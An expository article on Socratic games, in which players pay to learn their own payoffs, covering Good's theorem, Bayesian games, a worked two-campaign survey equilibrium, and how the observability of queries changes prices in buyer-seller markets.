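# Games in which players pay to learn their own payoffs before they act

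## What a question is worth to someone unsure of their own payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Most of its models assume that players know what every outcome is worth to them, or have a fixed amount of information about it. But a firm bidding for an oil lease does not know how much oil is under the ground, and a student ranking schools may never have visited any of them. Both can learn more before they commit, by spending money or time. In *Playing Games in Many Possible Worlds* (2006), Lepinski, Liben-Nowell and colleagues defined a general model of games with this extra step. They called them Socratic games because the players ask questions before they act.

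Even a person with no opponents must decide how much to pay for an answer, and decision theorists solved that problem decades earlier. Describing their solution and the games that build on it requires some standard vocabulary.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number (the payoff) to every combination of actions. Nachbar's *Game Theory Basics I* (2023) begins with Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Payoffs represent preferences, not necessarily money, so a player who dislikes risk or cares about a friend's winnings has a different utility function. Players judge gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, so the distances between payoffs matter as well as their order. Against an opponent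 who plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/2, rock and scissors each have an expected payoff of 1/6, while paper has −1/3.

Nachbar builds a payoff from a rule that determines what happens when the players act and a function that determines how much each player likes the outcome. A person can be unsure of either. The oil company does not know what it will get. A diner ordering an unfamiliar dish may know exactly what will arrive but not whether they will enjoy it. The arithmetic is the same for both because neither knows which payoff goes with which act.

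A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with set probabilities, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, as when two firms divide a market of fixed size. It is zero-sum if that number is 0, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Every two-player zero-sum game has a value V, which means that one player can guarantee an average payoff of at least V whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can likewise guarantee at least −V. In Rock-Paper-Scissors V is 0, and either player can guarantee it by playing each action a third of the time.

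In a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Roth (2017), in *Correlated Equilibria*, illustrates this with two drivers at a crossing. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go each gets −100. It is a Nash equilibrium for one driver to go and the other to stop, because the waiting driver would cause a crash by moving. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver stops with probability 100/101 and has an expected payoff of 0. A traffic light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other raises each driver's expected payoff to 1/2, and neither has a reason to disobey as long as the other obeys. This is a correlated equilibrium, a random recommendation of actions that each player is willing to follow, and the drivers could not reproduce it by randomising independently.

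### Possible worlds and queries

Lepinski and colleagues use a set of possible worlds to model players who do not know their payoffs. Each possible world completely specifies every player's payoffs, and exactly one of them is the real world. The players share a prior, which is the set of probabilities they assign to the worlds before anyone asks a question. A query is a question about the real world that a player can buy before acting, and a signal is the answer.

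Formally, a query is a function q that assigns a signal to every world. A player who receives the signal s learns only that the real world is one of the worlds w for which q(w) = s. A query therefore creates a partition, which sorts the worlds into groups so that each world belongs to exactly one group. The most informative query puts each world in its own group, and a useless one puts them all in a single group.

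Suppose a used-car buyer considers four possible worlds: the car is sound (probability 0.5), only the engine is faulty (0.2), only the gearbox is faulty (0.2), or both are faulty (0.1). A mechanic can test the engine. If it passes, the buyer rules out the two worlds with a faulty engine and rescales the probabilities of the other two to add up to 1. A sound car now has probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and a car with only a faulty gearbox has about 0.29. If the engine fails, the probability is 2/3 that only the engine is faulty and 1/3 that both are. Updating probabilities this way is called conditionalization, the standard Bayesian way to learn from evidence. Although the mechanic doesn't inspect the gearbox, the test also changes the probability of a gearbox fault, which falls from 0.3 to about 0.29 if the engine passes and rises to 1/3 if it fails.

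Partitions can also represent unreliable answers. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow consider a bettor who can listen to a tipster's forecast about a racehorse, Red Rum, though the tipster may be wrong. They separate four cases, one for each pairing of forecast and result. A bettor who hears the tip learns the forecast but not the result.

### The one-person case

A person faces two equally likely worlds and has no opponents. A safe act pays 3 in either world, while a risky act pays 10 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. Before acting, the person can make one query, and the answer identifies the world.

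| Plan | Good world | Bad world | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe act | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the risky act | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask, then take the better act | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

Without the answer, the person takes the risky act and expects a payoff of 5. With it, they expect 6.5. The query therefore raises their expected payoff by 1.5 before subtracting its cost, so it is worth buying at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 2. The whole gain comes from the bad world, which occurs half the time. There, the answer leads the person to switch from the risky act, which pays 0, to one that pays 3, and half of that gain of 3 is 1.5. In the good world, the answer adds nothing because they would have taken the risky act anyway.

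The query's value depends on p, the prior probability of the good world. An uninformed person expects the larger of 3 and 10p, and an informed one expects 10p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 + 7p. The difference is 7p when p is below 0.3 and 3(1 − p) above that. The value therefore peaks at 2.1 when p = 0.3, where the two acts are tied. At even odds it is only 1.5, though the person is then least sure which world is real. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows the general case as a graph. Plotted against the probability, the expected payoff of the best uninformed choice sags below the straight line joining its two ends. That straight line is the expected payoff of a fully informed choice, and the vertical gap between the two is the value of the information.

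A query can resolve a lot of uncertainty and still be worth nothing to someone who cares only about the payoff, when no answer would change what they do. If the risky act's payoff in the bad world rises from 0 to 4, the person still doesn't know whether they will get 10 or 4, but the risky act now beats the safe one in both worlds. They will choose it whatever the answer, so they expect 7 whether or not they ask.

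The same thing happens with weaker evidence. Suppose a bet on Red Rum wins or loses a dollar, and the tipster forecasts a win half the time. If the horse wins 60 percent of the races in which the tipster backs it and 20 percent of the others, the bettor should bet only after a favourable tip. Each such bet brings 20 cents on average, so the tip is worth 10 cents. If the 60 percent falls to 45, the tip is still informative, since the horse is more than twice as likely to win after a favourable tip. But even then a bet loses money on average, so the bettor should not bet after either forecast, and the tip is worth nothing.

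### Good's theorem

The general formula follows the same steps. Write P(s) for the probability of receiving signal s, E[u(a)] for the expected payoff of act a under the prior, and E[u(a) | s] for its expected payoff after the signal s. Then

value of q = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

The value of a question is the difference between two expected payoffs. The first is the expected payoff from the player's best act after hearing the answer, averaged over all possible answers. The second is the expected payoff from the best act given what the player knows now. The player should buy the question if the difference exceeds the question's cost.

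In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this difference is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof, which turns on the order of two operations. Let g(a, s) stand for P(s) · E[u(a) | s], the part of act a's expected payoff that comes from the cases where the answer is s. Adding g(a, s) over all the signals gives back E[u(a)], so the claim reduces to

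Σₛ maxₐ g(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ g(a, s)

The person picks the best act for each answer on the left side, and one act for all answers on the right. Someone who can choose separately could still choose the same act every time, so the left side cannot be smaller. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy: if a government gives each US state the tax regime that suits it best, its citizens' total income cannot be lower than under a single nationwide regime. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best after every possible answer, which is again the case of the worthless query.

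Good was answering a puzzle in the philosophy of probability. One school held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a probability based on little evidence is as correct as one based on a lot, and A. J. Ayer had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer the one based on more. Good replied that it is better to act on. Others had found the argument before him. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a short manuscript from the 1920s published long after his death, contains a version of it. Torsell also credits Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who showed in 1931 that a person choosing among repeated bets expects to gain at least as much with more information as with less, and L. J. Savage, who proved the theorem independently in 1954.

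The result concerns expectations, so someone who listens to a misleading tip can still end up worse off than someone who doesn't. It also depends on conditions that matter more once there are other players. The information has to be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and involves no lost opportunities. Asking must not alter the thing asked about. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when asked whether he is sure it is dry, replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. The person must also expect to update correctly and then choose the best act, because someone who reliably picks the worst act gains nothing from knowing more.

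The state of the world must also not depend on the act. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show what can happen when this condition fails. In this thought experiment, a person can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Some decision theorists value an act by how good the news of it would be, so they treat the contents of the closed box as if they depended on the choice. On that view the person should turn down a free look inside, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Causal decision theorists reply that the contents are already fixed, and in Savage's framework, which Good's proof uses, the states do not vary with the act.

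Ahmed and Salow attack a less obvious premise, that observations form a partition. Their example is an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance is accurate only to within one position, so a person who sees the hand at 53 can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. When the position is odd, the glance therefore makes an even position look twice as likely as an odd one, and when it is even, the reverse. Before looking, the person would refuse to pay 60 cents for a bet on either parity that returns a dollar if it wins, but after looking they would buy the losing bet every time. The example works only if someone can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what that evidence is, and many philosophers deny that this is possible. Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle the dispute, but they argue that Good's theorem is not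 a platitude if it depends on the outcome. The problem does not arise in a Socratic game, because every query is a partition by definition and the players know which signal they have received.

### Harsanyi's Bayesian games

Good's theorem covers a single decision maker, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that its guarantee can break down in games. Game theorists had separately studied players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. If two rival firms do not know each other's costs, the first must guess the second's costs, what the second guesses about the first's costs, what the second thinks the first has guessed, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by replacing the uncertain game with one that opens with a lottery. Chance assigns each player a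 type, which sums up everything that player privately knows, such as a firm's own costs and what it has heard about its rival. All players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only their own type.

This is a Bayesian game. Its equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which a strategy lists an action, possibly a random one, for every type the player might be. For example, a firm may cut its price if its costs are low and hold it if they are high. Each type of firm does the best it can given the probability of each type of rival and how that type behaves.

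Harsanyi explicitly allowed for players who do not know their own utility functions. When a payoff depends on a fact that no player knows, each player in his model uses the expected value of that payoff. In the two-world example, the risky act would therefore be worth 5. Alternatively, the person's type could include knowledge of the world, in which case they would expect 6.5 before learning their type. But players in a Bayesian game receive their information from the opening lottery, so the person cannot choose to pay 1 to go from not knowing the world to knowing it.

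Lepinski and colleagues make that purchase a separate move in the game. The value of an answer is harder to calculate than in the one-person case, because the payoff u(a) in the formula now also depends on the opponent's action, and the opponent may be buying answers at the same time.

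## The Socratic game and a worked example of two campaigns

Lepinski and colleagues introduce their model with an example set in late October 1960. The strategists of John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign are deciding whether to spend their remaining advertising budget in California or New York, but they do not know how well their advertisements would work in either state. A survey of voters would help, but it costs money, and a more accurate one costs more. Richard Nixon's strategists have the same problem.

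### The puzzle behind the model

Lepinski and colleagues, four computer scientists who presented their paper at a conference on electronic commerce in June 2006, started from psychological research on people who cope badly with many options. In one experiment, by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, students were more likely to do an extra-credit assignment, and did it better, when they chose from a short list of topics than from a long one. This is odd, because a person can ignore unwanted options. Some psychologists suggest that people compare their choice with an imaginary option that combines the best features of all the others. Lepinski and colleagues offered an economic explanation, that learning about options takes time, so a person with more of them must spend longer to find a good one.

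The cost of information can explain why someone examines only a few of many options, but it does not fully explain why a longer list would hurt them. A student with a long list could look at six random topics and ignore the rest, and should then do as well as a student given a random list of six.

The evidence for the effect is also mixed. Meta-analyses disagree, and Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, found that a wider choice of charities increased donations and improved the donors' experience. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, tested whether people choose better when choosing takes less effort. Their participants picked films from sets of 6 to 24. When the sets contained only films the participant had rated highly, choices took 5.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 seconds for sets of low-rated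 films. But the picks fell further short of the best film available, and the shortfall grew with the size of the set. In a second experiment, participants also chose faster, but not better, from sets built around films they had bookmarked earlier.

Seo and colleagues conclude that people saved the effort instead of using it to compare more carefully. They suggest that little was at stake when every film was attractive. But in their own data, ratings varied more within the attractive sets than within the unattractive ones, so finding the best film should have been worth more there. The Socratic model does not depend on how this debate ends, because it assumes that players correctly weigh the cost of an answer against its benefit, whether or not real people do.

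### The seven components

An invented example, not taken from the 2006 paper, illustrates the model. Either California or New York will decide an election, with probability 1/2 each. Two campaigns, Player I and Player II, can each advertise in only one state. If both advertise in the decisive state, Player I wins 1 from Player II. Otherwise neither wins anything. Before advertising, either campaign can buy a survey that identifies the decisive state.

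Lepinski and colleagues define a Socratic game by seven components:

| Component | Meaning | In the campaign game |
|---|---|---|
| A | The actions open to each player | Advertise in California or in New York |
| W | The possible worlds | California is decisive, or New York is |
| u | Each player's payoff function in each world | Player I wins 1 from Player II if both advertise in the decisive state |
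| S | The signals that queries can return | "California", "New York" or a blank |
| Q | The queries open to each player | The survey, or an empty query that always returns a blank |
| p | The prior over the worlds | 1/2 for each |
| δ | The cost of each query to each player | Survey: 0.1 for Player I, 0.3 for Player II. Empty query: 0 |

Each player makes exactly one query, so the game needs a free empty query for players who do not want to ask anything. A bundle of several questions can count as one query with its own price.

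The game starts when chance draws the real world from the prior, and neither player sees the result. Both players choose their queries at the same time and receive their signals. Then both choose their actions, again at the same time. If the real world is w, the payoff to Player I is

u_I(a_I, a_II; w) − δ_I(q_I)

where a_I and a_II are the two actions and q_I is Player I's query. Player II's payoff has the same form. A player pays the same price whatever the answer turns out to be, even if it makes no difference to what they do. The money also leaves the game, since it goes to a pollster and not to the rival. A Socratic game can therefore have a zero-sum game in every possible world and still not be zero-sum as a whole.

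The last thing to specify is what players see of each other's queries, and there are three possible rules. If queries are unobservable, players learn only the answers to their own, as when a campaign telephones voters and tells nobody. If queries are observable, players also see which query the other made but not the answer, as when reporters discover that a campaign has hired a pollster. If queries are public, everyone sees the answers too, so all players rule out the same worlds and nobody has private information by the time they act. Lepinski and colleagues concentrate on unobservable and observable queries, but suggest that public queries suit corporate espionage, leaks to the media or research done in plain view.

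### Too many plans

A pure strategy is a plan without randomness. In a Socratic game, it consists of a query and a response function, which assigns an action to each signal the query could return. In the campaign game, a player who surveys has four response functions: advertise in the state the survey indicates, advertise in the other state, always choose California, or always choose New York. A player who does not survey picks one of the two states. If queries are unobservable, a player therefore has six pure strategies.

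The number of pure strategies grows very quickly with the number of signals. Suppose a query can return 10 signals and the player has 3 actions. The player has 3 choices after each signal, so this query alone has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 response functions. With five such queries, the player has 295,245 pure strategies. If the opponent has as many, a table of one player's payoffs needs about 87 billion entries. Observable queries increase the number much further, because a response can then also depend on which of the opponent's five queries the player saw. The player must then plan for 50 situations instead of 10, so each query has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, response functions.

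Many random mixtures of these plans have the same effect. Suppose a campaign surveys and then tosses a coin to decide between following the survey and doing the opposite. Whichever signal the survey gives, the campaign is equally likely to advertise in California and in New York. Tossing a coin between "always California" and "always New York" gives the same odds after each signal. The two mixtures differ only in how the action after one signal is correlated with the action after the other, which has no effect on the game because a campaign never receives both signals.

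Lepinski and colleagues therefore describe a player's behaviour with two sets of probabilities. Query probabilities are how often the player makes each query, and response probabilities are how often the player takes each action after a given query and signal. In the example with five unobservable queries, this takes 5 + 5 × 10 × 3 = 155 numbers instead of 295,245. For a mixture of pure strategies, the response probability of action a after query q and signal s is the total probability of the plans that make query q and take action a after signal s, divided by the total probability of making q. Game theorists call the result a behavioural strategy, and the 2006 algorithms rely on it. It is equivalent to the original mixture as long as players remember their queries and signals.

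With unobservable queries, Player I's expected payoff is

Σ p(w) · P(q_I) · P(q_II) · P(a_I | q_I, s_I) · P(a_II | q_II, s_II) · [u_I(a_I, a_II; w) − δ_I(q_I)]

The sum covers every combination of a world, two queries and two actions. The signals s_I and s_II are what the queries return in world w. Each term is the probability of one complete course of play multiplied by Player I's payoff from it. With observable queries, the response probabilities can also depend on the other player's query.

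### What a survey is worth to each campaign

Suppose neither campaign has surveyed. If both advertise in the same state, that state is decisive half the time, so Player I expects 1/2. If they advertise in different states, Player I gets 0. Neither should favour one state, because Player I would match Player II's favourite and Player II would avoid Player I's. Each therefore tosses a fair coin to choose a state. They choose the same state half the time, and that state is decisive half the time, so Player I's expected winnings are 1/4.

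If only Player I has surveyed, Player I always advertises in the decisive state. Player II has to guess, and each state is decisive with probability 1/2, so Player I expects to win 1/2. If Player II has surveyed, Player II advertises in the state that does not matter, and Player I wins nothing, whether or not Player I has also surveyed.

| Player I's expected winnings, before survey costs | Player II has no survey | Player II has a survey |
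|---|---|---|
| Player I has no survey | 1/4 | 0 |
| Player I has a survey | 1/2 | 0 |

The value of a survey thus depends on whether the rival has one. Player I gains 1/4 from a survey if Player II has none, and nothing if Player II has one. Player II's survey prevents a loss of 1/4 if Player I has none, and 1/2 if Player I has one.

Cuff's *State Information in Bayesian Games* (2009) works out the same four cases for another zero-sum game, in which players don't pay for information. There are two equally likely states. Player A can bet on a state or take a cautious action, and betting on the wrong state is ruinous. Player A's expected payoff is 1/2 if neither player knows the state, 3/2 if only A knows, 0 if only B knows and 3/4 if both know. Knowing the state is therefore worth less to Player A when B also knows it (3/4 rather than 1), but more to Player B when A also knows it (3/4 rather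 than 1/2).

In both games, one player's information is worth 1/4 less when the opponent is also informed, while the other player's is worth 1/4 more. The loss and the gain must be equal in a zero-sum game because both come from the same sum: A's payoff when only A knows, plus A's payoff when only B knows, minus A's payoffs when both know and when neither knows.

The games differ in how players use what they know. An informed campaign always acts on its survey, but when both players in Cuff's game know the state, Player A bets on it only a quarter of the time and otherwise takes the cautious action. If A always bet on the real state, B could predict A's action.

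### How often each campaign should ask

Subtracting the cost of the surveys gives the net payoffs, with Player I's first in each cell:

| | Player II does not survey | Player II surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Player I does not survey | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.3 |
| Player I surveys | 0.4, −0.5 | −0.1, −0.3 |

None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If neither campaign surveys, Player I can buy a survey and get 0.4 instead of 0.25. Player II then does better by also buying one, which reduces its loss from 0.5 to 0.3. That makes Player I's survey useless, so Player I stops paying for it. Player II can then drop its own survey and lose 0.25 instead of 0.3, which brings both campaigns back to where they began.

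The campaigns must therefore randomise, and a player is willing to randomise only between options with the same expected payoff. Let y be the probability that Player II surveys. Player I expects (1 − y)/2 − 0.1 from surveying and (1 − y)/4 from not surveying. These are equal when (1 − y)/4 = 0.1, so y = 0.6. Now let x be the probability that Player I surveys. Player II expects −0.3 from surveying and −(x/2 + (1 − x)/4) = −(1 + x)/4 from not surveying. These are equal when x = 0.2.

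In equilibrium, Player I surveys with probability 0.2 and Player II with probability 0.6. Player I's net payoff is 0.4/4 = 0.1, and Player II's is −0.3. These add up to −0.2, a combined loss equal to the campaigns' average total spending on surveys (0.2 × 0.1 by Player I plus 0.6 × 0.3 by Player II).

Both campaigns would be better off if nobody sold surveys. Player I's expected payoff would be 0.25 instead of 0.1, and Player II's would be −0.25 instead of −0.3. A cheaper survey can also hurt the player who buys it, which could never happen to a player with no opponent. If Player I's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the same equations give y = 0.8 and leave x at 0.2. Player I buys surveys as often as before, but Player II buys them more often, and Player I's net payoff falls to 0.05.

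The equilibrium is the same whether or not the campaigns see each other's queries. A campaign that has surveyed knows where to advertise whatever its rival has done: Player I goes to the decisive state and Player II to the other one. A campaign that has not surveyed tosses a coin, and seeing its rival's query would give it no reason to do anything else. In either state, an uninformed Player I expects to win nothing if Player II has surveyed and 1/4 if Player II is tossing a coin. An uninformed Player II likewise expects to lose 1/2 in either state if Player I has surveyed and 1/4 if Player I has not. The payoffs in the table and the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 therefore hold under both rules. Public queries would be different, because Player II would also learn from Player I's survey which state to avoid.

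### Bayesian games and spies

In the equilibrium with unobservable queries, Player II faces a rival who knows the decisive state with probability 0.2. A Bayesian game can represent this by giving Player I three types, one for each answer to the survey and one for having no answer. The opening lottery would assign one of the first two types with a total probability of 0.2. But that probability would be part of the game's description, so it would stay at 0.2 if the price of a survey changed. In the Socratic game it comes from the players' choices, so if Player II's survey cost 0.4 instead of 0.3, Player I would survey with probability 0.6.

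Lepinski and colleagues point out that Bayesian games are a special case of Socratic games, in which each combination of types is a possible world and each player has a single free query that reveals their own type. An ordinary game with known payoffs is a simpler special case, with one world and one empty query per player.

A query can reveal facts about the world but not what the opponent will do. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) covers games in which one player pays for a chance to learn the action the opponent has chosen. In the campaign game, a reliable spy in Player I's office would be worth as much to Player II as a survey, because Player II could advertise wherever Player I did not, and lose nothing, without finding out which state was decisive.

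### Noisy signals

Real surveys make mistakes. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki had earlier developed a similar model that can allow for this, because a query produces a new probability distribution over the worlds instead of a list of those still possible. They were interested in mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of auctions and other institutions. Their *Information in Mechanism Design* (2005) reviews research on what happens when participants can acquire or disclose information.

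Suppose the survey is right about the decisive state only 80 percent of the time. If Player I follows it and Player II tosses a coin, they meet in the decisive state with probability 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. The survey is therefore worth 0.15 to Player I against an uninformed rival, instead of the 0.25 it would be worth if it were always right.

As with the racehorse tipster, a partition can represent this survey if the worlds also specify whether the survey is right, which turns two worlds into four. But each additional survey that makes its own errors doubles the number of worlds. Ten such surveys need 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 worlds, while a table that lists the probability of each survey's answers in each of the two original worlds has only 40 entries.

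Lepinski and colleagues show that their model with unobservable queries becomes equivalent to Bergemann and Välimäki's once a query can return its signals at random. Their methods for computing equilibria still work if each query comes with a table of its signal probabilities. Lepinski and colleagues leave open how to compute equilibria when the table is too large to write out and the players have only a shorter description of the probabilities.

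Economists still use noisy signals to model players who learn their own payoffs. The bidders in *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) pay to learn more about their own valuations before they bid. In *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), two firms decide whether to enter a market, and each can pay for information about an unknown part of its own profit.

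### When thinking has a price

A player can also have all the relevant facts and still not know their payoffs, because working them out takes effort. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) describe a person who sees a long odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. In traditional game theory, the person should always work out the answer, however long the number is. In practice, most people would decline once the calculation took more effort than the extra dollar was worth.

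A Socratic game can represent this choice, with "prime" and "composite" as the possible worlds and a primality test as the query. One of those worlds is mathematically impossible, but the player does not know which. A conclusive test is worth $1 to a player who would otherwise decline.

Halpern and Pass go further by having players choose computer programs, with payoffs that can depend on how long a program runs, how much memory it needs or whether it uses random numbers. Such a game may have no Nash equilibrium. Their example is a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors that subtracts 1 from a player's payoff if their program always makes the same move and 2 if it randomises. Against any opponent, some single move does at least as well as any mixture before the deduction, which is smaller for a single move, so nobody would randomise in an equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one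 of them can gain by switching to another move.

A Socratic game with finitely many worlds, queries, signals and actions has an equilibrium, because players can randomise for free and Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The campaign game would have no equilibrium if players had to pay even a small fee to randomise. Each campaign is indifferent between the plans it mixes, so it would pick one of them and save the fee. But no pair of fixed plans is stable. If Player II always advertised in California without a survey, Player I would go there too, and Player II would then move to New York. If Player II surveyed, Player I would not, and Player II could then avoid Player I's fixed choice of state without paying for a survey.

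An equilibrium can fail to exist even without a direct charge for randomness. Halpern and Pass consider players who compute for free up to some limit and pay after that. No fixed number of fair coin tosses can produce a probability of exactly 1/3, so a program that plays each move in Rock-Paper-Scissors with that probability must sometimes run past the limit. The same problem would arise with the campaigns' probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6.

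Halpern and Pass see the missing equilibrium as an advantage of their approach because it offers a reason why Rock-Paper-Scissors champions do not simply play each move a third of the time. They also prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, mainly that randomising is free. Their players pay to run a program but not to work out which program is best. Lepinski and colleagues assume still more reasoning power, since the campaigns must buy their facts but can work out the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for free.

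## When it matters whether others see you ask

In the campaign game, neither side had a reason to act differently after seeing its rival buy a survey. In other games, players often do have a reason. A car dealer who notices that a customer has hired a mechanic may quote a different price, and the new price may matter more to the customer than anything the mechanic finds. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers a person's expected payoff, does not account for such reactions.

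### A forecast that spoils the insurance

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that a community of cautious people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet. For example, suppose two farmers know that one of them will harvest 4 sacks of corn and the other none, with each equally likely to get the corn. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with, so a second sack adds less than the first.

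If the two farmers agree beforehand to share the harvest, each gets 2 sacks and a utility of √2, or about 1.41. If a forecaster names the lucky farmer before they can agree, that farmer has nothing to gain from sharing and keeps all 4 sacks, for a utility of 2, while the other gets none, for a utility of 0. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. A single sack for certain would also give a utility of 1, so to prevent the announcement, each farmer would give up as much as one of their two sacks from sharing.

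The harm depends on timing, because the forecast changes nothing if the farmers have already signed their agreement. Hirshleifer thought this order of events was more realistic, since people trade all the time. He also acknowledged that a forecast can be useful if people still have time to change what they produce. That gain might or might not make up for the lost insurance.

In Hirshleifer's example, a forecast is valuable to someone who hears it alone but worth nothing to anyone if everybody hears it. Everyone owns the same claims to future corn, 200 units if one state of the world occurs and 80 if the other does. Claims on the first state trade at 0.3 units of present corn each, and claims on the second at 0.5. Someone who secretly learns that the first state will occur can sell their 80 worthless claims for 40 units of present corn and use it to buy 133 more claims on the first state,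 at the expense of the people they trade with. If everybody learns it, nobody will buy the worthless claims, and people end up with the corn they would have had anyway.

Private knowledge may not improve production. In Hirshleifer's model, each person can invest one unit of present corn to produce extra corn in one of two states. A person who alone knows that the first state will occur still invests for the second, because claims to corn in the second state sell for more until others learn which state will occur.

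### A buyer, a seller and three rules

The forecaster's announcement works like a public query. To see what the other two rules do, take an invented market with one buyer and one seller. A good is worth either 2 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability, and neither side knows which. It costs the seller nothing to supply. The buyer can pay 0.1 to learn what it is worth to her. The seller then names a price, and she accepts if the price is no higher than the value she expects. (In a Socratic game both players act at once, so her action would be the highest price she will accept.)

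If she could not learn her value, she would expect it to be 2.5. The seller would charge 2.5, and she would gain nothing.

Suppose the seller sees whether the buyer has learned the good's value, but not what she learned. An informed buyer always buys at a price of 2, which earns the seller 2. She buys at a price of 3 only half the time, which earns the seller 1.5 on average. The seller therefore charges her 2. She gains 1 if the good is worth 3 and nothing if it is worth 2, which averages 0.5, or 0.4 after the 0.1 cost of learning. She chooses to learn because she would get 0 if she stayed ignorant.

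She never uses the answer, though, because at a price of 2 she buys regardless of what she learns. Her query is worthless in the one-person sense, and she pays for it only because an informed customer gets a lower price.

This arrangement is no longer an equilibrium if the seller cannot see whether the buyer has learned. If the seller were sure that she had, the price would be 2, and she could save the 0.1 by not learning, since the seller would not notice. If the seller were sure that she had not, the price would be 2.5. She would then gain by learning, because she could refuse the good when it was worth 2 and make 0.5 when it was worth 3. That is worth 0.25 on average, more than the 0.1 it costs to learn. Since the seller cannot be sure either way in equilibrium, both sides have to randomise.

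Let λ be the probability that the buyer learns the good's value. A price of 2 always sells. A price of 2.5 fails only when she has learned that the good is worth 2, which happens with probability λ/2, so it brings in 2.5 × (1 − λ/2) on average. The seller is indifferent between the two prices when this equals 2, which gives λ = 0.4. A price of 3 would then bring in only 0.6 on average, because it would sell only to a buyer who had learned that the good is worth 3.

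Let h be the probability that the seller charges 2.5. An ignorant buyer gains 0.5 at the low price and nothing at the high one, so her expected gain is 0.5 × (1 − h). An informed buyer also averages 0.5 at the low price, but she averages 0.25 at the high one. Learning therefore raises the buyer's expected gain by 0.25h, and she is indifferent when this equals the cost of 0.1. That gives h = 0.4 and an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after any cost of learning.

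If the seller also sees what the buyer learns, he charges her exactly what the good is worth to her. Learning would then cost her 0.1 and bring her nothing, so she stays uninformed.

| What the seller sees | Buyer learns | Price | Buyer's net payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | With probability 0.4 | 2.5 with probability 0.4, otherwise 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| The query | Always | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
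| The query and the answer | Never | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

This buyer would like the seller to see that she consulted the mechanic, but not what she learned. If her query is secret, her payoff falls by 0.1 and the seller gains nothing. Part of the lost value is her expected spending on queries, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which is less than she spends when the seller can see whether she asks. Most of it comes from failed sales. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, she has learned that the good is worth 2 and the seller asks for 2.5, so the good goes unsold.

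Whether the seller sees the buyer's query matters less as the query gets cheaper. For any cost c below 0.25, the same steps give the buyer 0.5 − c if the seller sees the query and 0.5 − 2c if he does not, and both approach 0.5 as c falls to zero.

### When answers are almost free

That reassuring limit depends on the buyer having little choice about what to learn. In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) study a buyer whose value can be anywhere between 0 and 1. She can secretly buy any signal about it, from a vague hint to the exact number, and pays more for a more informative one. She must learn before she hears the price, as when someone has to bring a car to the garage to get a quote. Their main result is that as the cost of information falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium possible when information is free.

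Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If learning is free, she may as well learn it exactly. The seller then charges 0.5 and sells half the time, for a profit of 0.25, and the buyer's payoff is 0.125. This is the best equilibrium with free learning for both of them. In the worst one, the seller charges about 0.715 and makes about 0.2, while the buyer gets slightly more than 0.04.

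In the worst equilibrium, the buyer leaves free information unused because she already learns from her signal whether her value is above or below the price of 0.715, and nothing else would change her decision at that price. Her signal is otherwise vague, which keeps the price high because the seller would earn no more by cutting it. A fully informed buyer would accept a price of 0.5 half the time, but this buyer would accept it only about 40 percent of the time, because her signal mixes some values above 0.5 with values below it.

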